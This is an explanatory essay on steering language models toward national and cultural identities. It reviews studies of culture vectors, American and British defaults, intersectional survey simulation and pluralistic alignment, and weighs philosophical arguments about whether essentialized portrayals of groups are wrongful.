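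The readable labels show what the vectors emphasize. Many of the features most specific to France, Italy and Spain concern food. Russia's most distinctive features concern sanctions and international relations, which the researchers attribute to how the training data portrays the country. Turkey's include Middle Eastern cuisine and Islam, and the Islam feature is also among Egypt's. This may help explain why, in the earlier study, the same model answered a request for a local dish with muhammara, a Syrian dip, when steered with the Turkish vector. A developer who can read the features could remove the one for sanctions before steering a model toward Russia, which isn't possible with an ordinary vector.

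### American and British defaults

Khanuja and colleagues also used the prototypes to measure which countries a model favors when the prompt doesn't mention one. They compared the features active in each text with all 22 prototypes and assigned the text to the closest one. For Gemma 2 9B, 33.1 percent of the texts were closest to the United States and 26.9 percent to the United Kingdom.

These figures show that the model's neutral style is much closer to American and British culture than to the cultures of the other 20 countries. However, the 60 percent of texts assigned to those two countries were not necessarily recognizable as American or British. The method has no category for a text without a culture, so it assigns even a neutral story about a kite to the nearest prototype.

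The researchers measured the imbalance with an index that is 0 when every country is the closest match equally often. It was 0.333 without steering, 0.115 with the country named, 0.051 with a vector and 0.045 with both. Naming the country still left 35 percent of the texts closest to the United States or the United Kingdom. The drop with the vectors is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers steered with the same features they used to measure the result. Adding Thai features to the model's activity will probably make the output score as more Thai on a test that counts Thai features, whether or not a Thai reader would notice a difference.

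### Rare or merely exotic

Khanuja and colleagues ran a test that doesn't depend on the features. They used the same 24 prompts as the earlier study and had two language models judge the texts, counting a comparison as a tie when the judges disagreed. Texts from the vector won 48 percent of the comparisons on cultural faithfulness and lost 24 percent against texts from a prompt that named the country. On rarity, which measures how obscure the cultural references are, they won 53 percent and lost 17 percent.

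This comes closer to a test at equal localization, because the researchers made each vector strong enough to beat the prompt's cultural score, so the vectors were not simply weaker. But choosing the strength this way builds some of the advantage in faithfulness into the test. The researchers didn't measure stereotypes or how much the texts differed from one another, so the study can't show whether the vectors avoided caricature.

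The higher rarity could be a good sign, since a model that always mentions the most famous thing about a country gives a shallow picture of it. But high scores could also go to customs that may be unfamiliar only to foreigners, such as tea in small glasses or slippers for visitors, as well as to things that are rare even within the country. The judges' instructions reserved the lowest scores for "globally well-known" concepts and the highest for very rare or insider knowledge.

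Some of the published examples look more exotic than local. When the researchers asked for a story about a boy and his kite and named Egypt, the model wrote about Youssef, whose grandfather had given him a red and gold kite. When they also added the steering vector, the narrator was Ka-Ra, who lived beside the Nile and had a wooden kite covered in hieroglyphs, with an image of the god Horus. The judges rated the second story higher for faithfulness (6 against 5) and rarity (4 against 3), although it sounds more like ancient Egypt in a film than a childhood in Egypt today.

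The Indian examples show the same tendency. When asked to review an imaginary gadget, the model described a tea maker with India named in the prompt, a "Spiritual Plasma Cooker" with only the vector, and a divine flute from the house of Lord Krishna with both. The flute scored 8 for faithfulness and 6 for rarity, compared with 7 and 2 for the tea maker. The tea maker is a cliché, but the flute is hardly a less stereotyped picture of India.

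A few examples can't show how common this is. Researchers could find out by asking residents how often they encounter the things the texts mention. References familiar to residents but not to people abroad would count as local knowledge, and references rare in both places would count as exotic.

The source sentences may also have raised the rarity scores. About half came from GPT-4.1, which the researchers had told to avoid clichés and write lesser-known facts. The prompt used for comparison included only where the user was from. Adding a request for lesser-known details of everyday life would have made the comparison fairer.

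### When the vector needs the country's name

The vectors did not help for every country. Against prompts that named the country, the Thai vector won 19 of 25 comparisons on faithfulness and lost 3. The Egyptian vector won 5 and lost 11, and the Israeli vector won 5 and lost 10. With so few comparisons, either of the last two results could be due to chance. Combining the vector with the country's name produced 13 wins and 5 losses for Egypt, and 9 wins and 6 losses for Israel. The researchers suggest that the model didn't identify the culture from the vector alone. That seems plausible for Egypt, since its vector shares a prominent feature with Turkey's.

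Research on other kinds of steering supports this explanation. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), vectors scored slightly higher than prompts at giving a model personality traits (90.8 against 87.9), but much lower at making it imitate public figures (51.4 against 89.1). National cultures involve a lot of knowledge and complex identity, which the researchers conclude vectors struggle to supply when they aren't already active in the context.

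In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, combining a vector with a description of a person from the country brought all three models closer to the survey's country averages than either method alone. However, the combination was most likely to overshoot in legal dilemmas, moving the model past the country's real position. In Gemma, the description mostly amplified the shift the vector had already caused. A strength that suits the vector alone may therefore be too strong once the prompt names the country. Khanuja and colleagues warned about over-steering, but they kept the strengths they had chosen for the vector alone when they combined the methods.

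On questions with known answers, a vector may add very little to a prompt. The system in *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* answered multiple-choice questions about everyday life in many regions, such as which sport men in Ireland most like to watch. Its prompt already named the region, and the researchers added a vector for the language. They made this vector by averaging the model's activity on 1,000 sentences in that language and subtracting the average for other languages. The largest gain in any one region was 1.5 percentage points, and accuracy fell in some regions. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so the language vectors changed something specific, but they didn't reliably improve accuracy.

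This is weak evidence against culture vectors, because the sentences were translations of the same texts. The vectors could capture what distinguishes Spanish from other languages but not how people in Mexico live. The study used the same Spanish vector for Spain, Mexico and Ecuador. For Arabic questions about Algeria, it used a vector for Kabyle, a Berber language. The study acknowledges that its method conflates language with culture.

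## What is wrong with an essentialized portrayal

A developer could accept every measurement of caricature and still ask who has a complaint. A false picture of a group may do nothing worse than mislead a researcher, and a statistically accurate one may still be insulting. The moral argument against essentialized portrayals needs four premises:

1. Steered output presents traits as belonging to people because of their group.
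2. Presenting traits this way misrepresents many members of the group.
3. Misrepresenting people like this wrongs or harms them.
4. The reasons for steering aren't strong enough to outweigh the wrong or harm.

If all four premises are true, developers shouldn't steer models to produce such output. The argument doesn't cover some kinds of output, because one of the premises doesn't apply to them.

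### Traits that seem to come from the group

A sentence can imply a connection between a group and a trait without stating it. Haslanger (2010), in *Ideology, Generics, and Common Ground*, gives the example "Women have noses". It's true, but it sounds odd, and a natural reply is that humans have noses. The sentence suggests that being a woman has something to do with having a nose. In the same way, she argues, "Women are submissive" suggests that they are submissive by nature. If nobody objects, the suggestion becomes part of the common ground, the assumptions that people in a conversation take for granted.

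She grants that women may be more submissive where men dominate. But the implied explanation is false, because the behavior comes from social arrangements. She would therefore reject the sentence, much as someone might say "He's not meeting a woman, he's meeting his wife" without denying that his wife is a woman. In a later essay, *The normal, the natural and the good* (2014), she argues that assumptions about essences enter conversations by default, which helps essentialist beliefs spread.

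Much steered output contains no such sentence. The tea is in the story about Biren because the model was told to write for an Indian child, but a reader of that story alone can't tell. The first premise is therefore most plausible for general statements, like the one about "the Arabian" in the *CulturePark* training data, and for stories that explain a character's conduct by nationality, even if only in a phrase such as "like any Turkish daughter". It also fits large collections of similar stories, although few readers see enough of them to notice the pattern.

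A writer can try to cancel the suggestion by giving the real cause, for example that women in a region rarely own land because parents leave it to sons. Haslanger thinks speakers can normally do this, but the striped-hair experiment in Rhodes and colleagues' review suggests that this doesn't always work with young children.

Changing "women" to "most women" can still produce a false claim. People accept "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" because the trait is dangerous, even though fewer than 1 percent of mosquitoes carry it. Haslanger describes a man who accepts a similar sentence about Black people and violence. When someone challenges him, he changes the claim to "most Black people", which is also false.

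### Accurate stereotypes

*Stereotypes And Stereotyping* (Blum, 2004) defines stereotypes as false or misleading generalizations that people hold rigidly, despite evidence against them. By this definition, any stereotyped portrayal misrepresents somebody. Blum rejects the common defense that stereotypes contain a "kernel of truth". Even if Irish people had a higher rate of alcoholism than other groups, most of them might not be alcoholics, whereas "Irish people are drunkards" implies that a large majority are.

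Rigidity matters to him as much as falsity. Someone who grows up hearing that Midwesterners are unfriendly but drops the belief as soon as they visit the Midwest was mistaken, but wasn't stereotyping. A steering vector has no beliefs, but it is rigid in a more literal way, because its push stays the same however much information about the character the prompt contains.

The psychologist Lee Jussim thinks his colleagues have greatly overstated how wrong stereotypes are. In *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, he counts more than 50 studies that compared stereotypes about demographic, national, political and other groups with the facts. He ranks stereotype accuracy among the largest effects in social psychology, where he says fewer than 5 percent of effects exceed a correlation of .50. In *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality* (2017), he argues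 more broadly that people's views of groups are usually at least moderately accurate and that their biases tend to be weak. Jussim (2018) grants that not all stereotypes are accurate.

Part of this disagreement is about what "stereotype" means. Blum wouldn't call an accurate generalization a stereotype. In *What is a Stereotype?*, Erin Beeghly argues for a neutral definition, so that whether stereotyping is always wrong remains an open question. Under a neutral definition, Jussim's evidence becomes a real objection to the second premise. If models learned their associations from people, and people are mostly right, the portrayals may be mostly right too.

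A high correlation doesn't rule out exaggeration. Suppose 10, 20 and 30 percent of people in three countries pray every day, and a model estimates 10, 40 and 70 percent. The estimates correlate perfectly with the real figures, although the model has tripled the gap between the first country and the last.

The evidence on national character is also less favorable to Jussim. In 2005, Antonio Terracciano and colleagues found almost no relation between beliefs about the typical personality in 49 cultures and the average ratings that people there gave themselves and others they knew. Critics replied that such ratings are a poor standard because people may judge one another by local norms.

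Even an accurate generalization doesn't describe every member of a group, so the second premise holds for output that portrays all members alike, even if Jussim is right. The premise fails for output that matches the real range of people and implies nothing false about why they differ.

### Treating people as individuals

Blum thinks stereotyping is bad even when it flatters the group and has no further consequences. The image of Asian Americans as hard-working students hides those who struggle at school. It also hides the rest of the good students' lives, such as going to parties and falling in love. It makes the group seem more different from everyone else than it is, an effect he calls moral distancing. These faults closely match uniformity and exaggeration, so his account is a reason to regard caricature as a moral fault as well as a statistical one.

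But people have to generalize about strangers. *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (Beeghly, 2018) describes a five-year-old who loses her mother in a grocery store, sees someone in a uniform and expects help. The child judges a stranger by group membership and does nothing wrong. A defensible duty to treat people as individuals has to allow such judgments.

According to the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, we treat someone as an individual if we use all the relevant information, statistical or not, that is reasonably available to us. The models in *Alignment by Stereotyping* passed this test when they worked from profiles, because the profiles gave them no individual information to ignore. A model would fail if it answered for a user as a typical member of her group even though she had described her own views. A developer who supplies a nationality without asking the user anything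 may also fail, depending on how hard it would have been to ask.

Benjamin Eidelson bases the duty on autonomy, people's capacity to shape their own lives. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020), he compares judging a person without regard to her choices to judging an artwork while ignoring everything the artist did to the raw materials. On his account, we must give reasonable weight to available evidence of how a person has shaped her life, and our predictions of what she will do must leave room for her to choose.

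The condition about choice distinguishes essentialism from ordinary generalization. In Beeghly's example, someone predicts that a woman at a party will pick up a baby. The prediction denies her a choice if it rests on the belief that biology compels women to love babies, but not if it rests only on what women tend to do. Similarly, a story can show a daughter obeying her father after weighing what she will give up, or it can present her obedience as what daughters of her nation are like. Counting obedient daughters wouldn't distinguish the two stories, because the behavior is the same in both.

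Neither philosopher forbids using statistics about groups. Eidelson argues that ignoring group membership can mean failing to treat people as individuals. If bias has lowered a Black applicant's grades, an admissions officer who disregards race will misread what the applicant has achieved.

Beeghly doubts that either account identifies what is fundamentally wrong with stereotyping. She imagines a bigot on a bus who passes a gay rights protest and silently thinks of the protesters as degenerates. He can't get off to learn about them, so he ignores no available information, and he believes they chose their way of life, so he doesn't deny their capacity to choose. He meets the conditions of both definitions but still wrongs the protesters. She also points out that failing to use all available information about a cup isn't wrong, so something else must explain why it matters with people.

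Her own answer, in *Disrespect, Harm, and Wrongful Stereotyping*, is that stereotyping is wrongful when it is disrespectful or harmful. Puddifoot (2026), in *Book Review*, reports that Beeghly's 2025 book treats these wrongs as "many and diverse". If that is right, there may be no single test for whether a portrayal is wrongful, and critics of steering need to name the disrespect or harm in each case.

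### Fictional characters and simulated respondents

A character in a generated story exists only in the text, so nobody can fail to respect her choices. A model also doesn't need any attitude toward real people to produce the story. The output may therefore seem incapable of wronging anyone.

On Eidelson's account of disrespect, a child who raises her middle finger at a stranger without knowing what it means has no disrespectful attitude, though the gesture is still disrespectful by social convention. He thinks such gestures matter morally only because of their effects. An adult who makes the gesture without a good reason, knowing how people will take it, also shows disrespect in the basic sense, because he doesn't give their hurt the weight it deserves. Even if a language model is like the child, a developer who knows that readers from a country find the model's portrayals demeaning, and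 keeps using them for no good reason, is more like the adult.

Works of fiction can also demean real people without naming them. Blum's example is the 2004 film *The Passion of the Christ*, which portrays the Roman soldiers mostly as sadists and the Jewish crowd as a bloodthirsty mob. He finds it hard to say which portrayal is worse in itself. But nobody today is likely to suffer for what people think of ancient Romans, while similar images of Jews helped incite massacres over many centuries. A statistic such as lift, which *StereoTales* used to find associations, doesn't take this history into account.

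Simulated respondents raise a different problem, because researchers use them to make claims about real people. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Miranda Fricker describes a kind of injustice in which people are never consulted because others assume, out of prejudice, that they have nothing worth hearing. A researcher who replaces a survey with a simulation also leaves people out, but usually to save money, so Fricker's charge of prejudice may not apply. It would apply if researchers interviewed people in rich countries and considered a simulation good enough for everyone else.

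If nobody would have run a survey anyway, the simulation doesn't deprive anyone of the chance to answer one. It can still mislead people who rely on it, as Ziaei's survey-trained model would mislead an aid organization about attitudes to wife-beating in Kenya.

### Harm to the people portrayed

Fricker is best known for a related idea, testimonial injustice, in which a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice. Her main example is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury disbelieves Tom Robinson, a Black man, despite strong evidence that he is innocent. Essentialized portrayals could feed such prejudices. An asylum official who has come to picture women from a certain country as timid may think a confident woman from that country is lying.

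Courts have shown a similar pattern. In a 2003 study of English cases, the political theorist Anne Phillips found that female defendants could use arguments about their culture mainly when they fitted the image of a subservient non-Western wife. A woman who didn't fit that image was less likely to benefit from such an argument, even if her culture had affected her just as much.

People may also adapt to how others classify them, a process the philosopher Ian Hacking called looping. In an example Haslanger summarizes, Hacking contrasts quarks, which don't change when physicists classify them, with women refugees. A woman at risk of deportation learns which characteristics she has to show to count as a refugee. She becomes a certain kind of person by living that way, and the meaning of the category may change with her. Laws and institutions create much of the pressure to adapt in this example,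 so looping is most likely where an institution uses a model's output, and much less likely with a bedtime story.

Looping also means that a portrayal could become more accurate by leading people to conform to it. Developers couldn't use accuracy gained this way to justify the portrayal.

These are explanations of how harm could happen, but there is little direct evidence that model output causes it. The Zarpie experiments didn't test model output. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that favored one side, and their own opinions shifted toward that side. This shows that a model can influence its users, but it didn't involve beliefs about a nation or an ethnic group.

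The evidence for older media isn't conclusive either. Blum concedes that it's rarely possible to trace a particular harm to a particular stereotype. The best evidence he had in 2004 was the psychologist Claude Steele's work on "stereotype threat", in which Black students did worse on a test when they were told that it measured intelligence. Later studies with larger samples have often found weaker effects or none.

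A more direct test would randomly assign people to read either essentialized or varied stories about a real country, then measure what they believe about its people and how much they trust a statement by someone from there. Until there are such results, the claim that essentialized portrayals are disrespectful has better support than the claim that they cause harm. The huge number of readers doesn't establish harm, because the average effect on each reader could be close to zero.

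### Who speaks for a disputed culture

Steering can also give one side of a dispute the authority to speak for everyone. In her 1998 essay "Essence of Culture and a Sense of History", Uma Narayan argues that supposedly ancient traditions often owe their status to recent politics. Only some communities in India practiced *sati*, the burning of a widow with her dead husband, but arguments between British officials and Indian elites helped turn it into a central "Indian tradition". In a common tactic she calls selective labeling, powerful people treat the changes they like as compatible with their culture and call other changes, especially those that benefit women, a betrayal of it.

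In *Dislocating Cultures* (1997), Narayan also answers the charge that feminism in India is a Western import. She traces her own feminism partly to her mother's unhappiness in her marriage, which she saw long before she read any feminist theory. A custom's critics can belong to the culture as fully as its defenders.

Michele Moody-Adams defends a similar view of moral disagreement in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997). She denies that cultures are integrated wholes with a single morality, and she thinks people in any society can question its practices. When they don't, it is often because of what she calls affected ignorance, a choice not to find out whether something they benefit from is wrong. An account of "the values of the culture" that relies on such people will leave out the objections they have avoided hearing.

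Phillips also argues in *Multiculturalism without Culture* (2007) that public policy should take cultural differences seriously without treating people as captives of their culture. She rejects the assumption that only Westerners act for reasons while everyone else just follows custom. Her view protects women who follow a custom as well as women who reject it.

An invented land dispute shows what this means for steering. In one region, parents leave their land to all their children, but custom expects daughters to sign their shares over to their brothers. In return, the brothers must take in a sister whose marriage fails. Seventy percent of men and 40 percent of women support the custom, or 55 percent overall. Dara's father has asked her to sign, and she asks a model what to do.

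If the model gives Dara the majority view of her culture, it tells her to sign. It then sides with most of the men against most of the women and presents their view as her culture's value. If support for the custom fell from 55 to 49 percent, the model's advice would reverse, even though few people had changed their minds. Drawing answers at random from the full range of opinion would be fairer in a simulated survey, but the advice Dara received would then depend on chance.

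A steering vector could make the bias worse. Suppose that only 10 percent of people in the comparison countries would support such a custom. The vector then encodes a difference of 45 percentage points in favor of signing. If these numbers translated directly into output, a model that supported signing 10 percent of the time without steering would support it 55 percent of the time at a strength of 1 and 100 percent of the time at a strength of 2. Refusing to sign is common both among local critics and abroad, so the subtraction makes refusal look foreign, which is the same accusation that Narayan's critics made against Indian feminists.

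The model can report that most people in the region support the custom without advising Dara as if she had no right to disagree. A defender of steering might object that the developer has no business overruling the majority, but this approach doesn't require that. The model could explain what the law allows, what her brothers would owe her, and why women in the region have reached different decisions. It would need a great deal of local knowledge to do this, but it wouldn't have to decide what the culture believes.

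### The moral cost of not steering

Measurements show that models lean toward American and British defaults, so leaving a model unsteered wouldn't make it neutral. Dara might get advice from an unsteered model that the land is legally hers and that she should keep it. If that advice doesn't account for her brothers' side of the bargain, she could lose the only home she would have after a divorce by following it. The advice would also favor one side of the dispute without reflecting what the dispute is about.

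Defaults can also affect how people express themselves. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha tested this with 118 Indian and American participants, who wrote about topics such as food and festivals with and without a model's suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indians' writing toward American styles and saved the Americans more effort than the Indians. A user who has to keep correcting such suggestions does extra work that an American user mostly avoids.

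Some philosophers who criticize stereotyping also give reasons to take groups into account. Blum argues that people want others to recognize their group identities as well as their individuality. In one of his examples, a Black man of Caribbean origin has a colleague who doesn't realize that Black people belong to different ethnic groups. He may feel that she has failed to acknowledge him, even if she never says anything negative about Black people. A model that writes everyone as a generic American could offend people in a similar way.

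Blum also distinguishes two uses of the same statistic. When he wrote, Latino students had the highest dropout rate of any major ethnic group in the United States. He thinks a teacher would be wrong to treat a particular Latino student as a likely dropout, but could be right to watch for early signs of trouble and offer help sooner. Similarly, a model that learns a user lives in Turkey can check which laws and holidays apply without assuming the user is religious.

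Many of the benefits of steering come from facts like these, and a model can use them without implying anything about what Turkish people are like. The fourth premise is therefore plausible when a developer could get the same benefit from a less essentialized portrayal. It is weaker when the purpose is to represent values. For example, cultural prompting brought GPT-4o's answers much closer to Jordan's averages, so a researcher who did not steer the model would have gotten a much less accurate picture of Jordanian opinion.

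### When a group simplifies itself

Groups sometimes have good reasons to present themselves as more united than they are. In 1985, the literary theorist Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak discussed historians who wrote about Indian peasants as if they shared one consciousness. She didn't believe they did, but she defended the approach as a "strategic use of positivist essentialism in a scrupulously visible political interest". The idea became known as strategic essentialism. Spivak later distanced herself from the phrase because people were using it to justify essentialism while forgetting that it was meant to be strategic.

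Abu-Lughod's warning that a flattering portrait can hide differences within a group applies here too, but members may decide that unity matters more than showing those differences. Suppose an indigenous council goes to court over a forest and tells the judge that its people have always regarded the forest as sacred, although some members want to sell timber. If the council described the disagreement in detail, it might lose the case and leave both sides without the forest.

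Now suppose a travel company uses the council's statement to steer a model that plays a villager for tourists. The words may be the same, but the company has no claim to defend, and the people it portrays gain nothing from the simplification. They also can't withdraw it. The council can change its story after the trial, or members can vote the council out, but the company will keep presenting the forest as sacred for as long as the product sells. If the company uses a steering vector, tourists can't see that anyone chose how to portray the villagers, so the simplification isn't "scrupulously visible" either.

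The company could ask the council for permission. This would answer the complaint that outsiders had imposed the portrait, but the members who want to sell timber would still have a reason to object. They may have accepted a united front in court because they needed to win the case, and accepting it there doesn't obviously give the council the right to speak for them to tourists.

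## Finer groups, distributions and individuals as alternatives

A developer who accepts that one council can't speak for every villager might steer the model toward a smaller group, such as young women in the village who want to sell timber. The model's portrayal should then fit a larger share of the people it covers. But people have usually written less about a smaller group, so the model has to combine what it associates with women, with young people and with the village.

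### Combining two identities

Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, tested whether models can simulate members of intersecting groups, such as Black Republicans. They start from the problem of small survey samples. One round of a major American survey panel includes only about thirty Black Republicans, so if half of them give a certain answer, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points. Researchers may therefore want to ask a model for a thousand simulated Black Republicans instead.

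The researchers used 15 rounds of the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, from 2017 to 2021. In each prompt, they described a group by one, two or three attributes, such as race, party and income, and asked the model to divide 1,000 hypothetical members among the answers to a question. Eight models produced about 21 million of these distributions. The researchers compared them with the answers of every real subgroup that had at least 20 respondents.

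In real subgroups, the differences in opinion associated with each identity combined almost additively. Suppose 50 percent of Americans support a policy, along with 70 percent of Black Americans and 35 percent of Republicans. Black Americans are 20 points above the average and Republicans 15 points below it, so the additive prediction for Black Republicans is 50 + 20 − 15 = 55 percent. A model that ignored race would give the Republican figure, 35 percent.

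The researchers compared a model's errors across groups to find out which identities it had used. Suppose that on a question with three answers, a model's figures for Black Americans are wrong by +10, −10 and 0 points, and its figures for Republicans by 0, +10 and −10. If it uses both identities for Black Republicans, the two errors should add up to +10, 0 and −10. If its error is +1, +9 and −10 instead, the cosine similarity is 0.996 with the Republican error and only 0.58 with the sum, which suggests that the model answered for Republicans and ignored race.

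A single identity explained the error better than the sum did in 75 to 81 percent of cases, depending on the model, including 79 percent for GPT-5.5 and 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, the newest models in the study. The test uses the better of two single identities, which favors them when the results are noisy. For GPT-4o-mini, the researchers estimated that a model that combined identities perfectly would still score 40 percent, and one that always used a single identity would score 84 percent. The actual score was 78 percent, which is 87 percent of the way from the lower estimate to the higher one. With three attributes, the full combination explained the error best in only 8 to 10 percent of cases.

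Much of a model's error is the same whatever identity the prompt names, which could confound this test, but removing the shared error gave similar results. In another version of the test, which used the answers themselves, the additive prediction beat the better single identity in 44 percent of cases for real people, where the maximum attainable was 49 percent. For GPT-4o-mini, the figure was 9 percent, with a maximum of 30.

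Changing the instructions did not reduce the models' reliance on one identity. Telling GPT-4o-mini to integrate both identities left its score unchanged. The same instruction raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 80 to 83 percent, and asking it to reason step by step raised the score to 86 percent, where a higher score means more reliance on one identity.

### Which identities disappear

Some attributes were wrong even on their own. The table shows the average share of a group that would have to change its answers to match the whole population.

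| Attribute | Real respondents | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 3.9% | 7.4% |
| Party | 7.1% | 13.0% |
| Race | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Religion | 8.8% | 9.3% |

GPT-4o-mini nearly doubled the differences associated with gender and party but was about right on average for race and religion, where the real differences are larger. Averages can hide large errors on particular questions. On worry about paying bills, 22 percent of real high earners would have had to change their answers to match the population, compared with 55 percent in the model's answers. On worry about jobs, the real figure for Hispanic respondents was 23 percent, but the model gave them exactly the same answers as everyone else.

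When two attributes competed, models dropped race and religion most often. Across five models, race prevailed 9.5 percentage points less often than its real influence would justify, and religion 5 points less often, while gender prevailed 12.5 points too often. GPT-4o-mini mostly dropped minority identities. Being Black, Hispanic, Asian, Jewish or atheist prevailed 19 to 23 points too rarely, while being white prevailed 16 points too often. A version of Llama trained only to predict text already underweighted race this much, so later training isn't the main cause in that model.

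GPT-4o-mini's distributions were also more varied than those of real subgroups, a result Rennard and Xypolopoulos call "a hedge, not a caricature". Other studies found evidence of uniformity, but in most of them the model played one person at a time, whereas here it had to estimate how 1,000 people would divide. A model can estimate that a group is divided and still give the same answer whenever it plays a member.

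For survey questions, adding up the real differences for each single attribute predicted a subgroup's answers much better than simulation did. About 6 percent of respondents in these estimates would have had to change their answers to match the real subgroup, compared with 24 percent in GPT-4o-mini's own estimates. Adding up the model's single-attribute figures didn't help, because those figures were already wrong. A researcher who has survey data on Black Americans and on Republicans can therefore estimate the views of Black Republicans without a language model. These results cover only multiple-choice questions in one country, and the two newest models answered questions from only two of the 15 rounds.

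### Crenshaw's intersections

Crenshaw (1989) introduced the term "intersectionality" in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, which is about discrimination law rather than opinion surveys. In one case she discusses, five Black women sued General Motors. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and all the Black women it hired after 1970 lost their jobs when it laid off its newest workers. The court found no sex discrimination because General Motors had hired white women during the years when it hired no Black women. It dismissed the race claim, suggested joining it to another race case against the company, and refused to let the women combine their race and sex claims.

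Crenshaw argues that Black women's experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". Rennard and Xypolopoulos point out that the additive survey results neither capture nor contradict her account. For example, a hypothetical company with 100 applicants from each group hires 60 white men, 30 white women, 30 Black men and no Black women. The effects are perfectly additive, since being a woman and being Black each reduce the number hired by 30. But a court that checks separately for women and for Black workers would find both and miss that the company hires no Black women.

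Multiple-choice answers are even further from Crenshaw's subject, because they record which option people chose, not what happened to them. A model could reproduce every answer percentage for Black women and still write stories that present their troubles as a list of problems about race followed by a list about gender.

The court in the General Motors case also worried about creating new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". This was a poor reason to reject the claim, since it concerned one group that the company had treated differently. The worry is more serious for a developer who wants ever finer groups. The survey study had 31 groups defined by one attribute, 405 defined by two and 1,355 defined by three. Each group still contains people who disagree, so a model steered toward older Black Republican women can portray them as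 all alike, just as it can with Americans.

### One perspective or a whole population

Instead of dividing the group further, a developer could try to reproduce the disagreement within it. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways for a model to represent different views:

- *Steerable pluralism*: the model can faithfully reflect a given perspective, such as a culture or a school of philosophy.
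- *Distributional pluralism*: the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.
- *Overton pluralism*: the model presents all the reasonable answers together. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that the public considers acceptable.

In the invented land dispute, 55 percent of people in Dara's region think daughters should sign over their land. A distributional model would support signing in 55 of every 100 conversations, while an Overton model would explain both positions in every conversation. Steerable pluralism doesn't settle what a model should do when told simply to reflect the region, because the region has no single view. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and warn that broad attributes can lead to stereotyping.

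Matching a distribution has its own problems. A model that copies a population's opinions will also repeat the harmful ones as often as people in that population hold them. Somebody has to choose the population. For open-ended requests there is often no data to match, since no survey records details such as how often kite stories by Kenyan writers mention a grandfather.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that developers should state whose judgments define success, such as those of a whole population, a country or a subgroup. It also identifies an opportunity for Overton pluralism within a particular group. For example, a model could tell Dara why women in her own region have reached different decisions.

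### Real respondents as a starting point

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* built its personas from real people's answers to the World Values Survey rather than from a label. The researchers took respondents from ten countries, including Ghana, Japan, Moldova and Jordan, and turned each person's answers about religion, authority, trust and similar topics into short descriptions. A model read one person's descriptions and gave a probability for each answer to a new question. The researchers then averaged the probabilities over everyone sampled from each country.

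This method predicted average answers better than naming the country or listing demographic attributes for most combinations of model and country. The gains were largest where the other methods did worst, as in Ghana. Its mix of values came from the country's own respondents, whereas the detailed profiles that made simulated countries too alike had attributes unconnected to the country.

The answers still varied much less than real ones. Researchers can spread out a model's probabilities by raising the temperature, but on a rating scale this also pulls the average toward the middle. The researchers therefore added a correction that keeps the average fixed:

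*q*ₖ ∝ *p*ₖ^(1/*T*) × exp(β*r*ₖ)

Here *p*ₖ is the model's original probability for answer *k*, *r*ₖ is that answer's value on the scale, *T* is the temperature, and β is the number that restores the original average. The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a model gives the answers 1 to 5 probabilities of 1, 4, 10, 70 and 15 percent, for an average of 3.94 and a variance of 0.50. At a temperature of 2, the average falls to 3.66. With the correction, the probabilities become about 3, 7, 14, 48 and 29 percent. The average returns to 3.94, but the variance is 0.92, compared with 0.50 originally.

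The researchers chose the temperature for each question using all the other questions, and the corrected distributions were much closer to the human ones. But the correction only changes the percentages. It can raise the share of people who answer 1 without giving the model any information about who they are or why they disagree. The method also needs an existing survey of the country's values, so it can extend a survey to new questions but can't replace one.

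### People who hold impossible combinations of views

A model could exactly match a population's percentages on every question and still simulate kinds of people who don't exist in it. Suppose half of a population supports one policy and the other half supports another, but nobody supports both. A model that draws the two answers independently gets both percentages right, yet a quarter of its simulated people support both policies.

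Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, looked for a related failure in ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. They steered Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, with prompts and compared it with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned on Reddit forums where members of each group answer questions. On 193 World Values Survey questions, the fine-tuned versions matched the real distribution of answers better for eight of the ten groups. The fine-tuned versions' answers often varied more than people's, while the prompted model's varied far too little.

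For every pair of questions, the researchers then measured whether groups with a high average on one also had a high average on the other, and compared the resulting pattern with the human one. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and two random halves of the human data scored 0.999 against each other. Both methods did badly. The prompted model scored 0.16, and the fine-tuned versions, which had done better on single questions, scored 0.09.

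These correlations compare group averages, so they don't show whether any one simulated person holds a believable set of views. Testing that would require a model to answer the whole questionnaire as the same person. Larger models may do better than Phi-3.

### Adding noise to an identity

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation*, vary simulated people by changing the model's internal activity. They make a steering vector for each value of an attribute, such as each religion or social class, by comparing the model's activity in that role with its average activity across all the roles for that attribute. Each simulated person gets a profile in the prompt, the matching vectors, and random noise meant to prevent "over-essentialization".

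They simulated 100 World Values Survey respondents with four models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the divergence from the human answers (0 is a perfect match) was 1.29 without steering and 0.40 with the new method. The best competing method, which gives each person a life story, reached 0.63. Without the noise, the new method's divergence was 0.57, so the noise made the overall distribution more realistic.

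The simulated people were not necessarily more realistic. The researchers set the amount of noise by how easily it changed a model's answers, not by how much the members of a group disagree. They also picked one of five languages at random for each sample, translated the prompt into it and added a vector for that language. A simulated Kenyan could therefore answer in Russian, which adds variety unrelated to Kenya.

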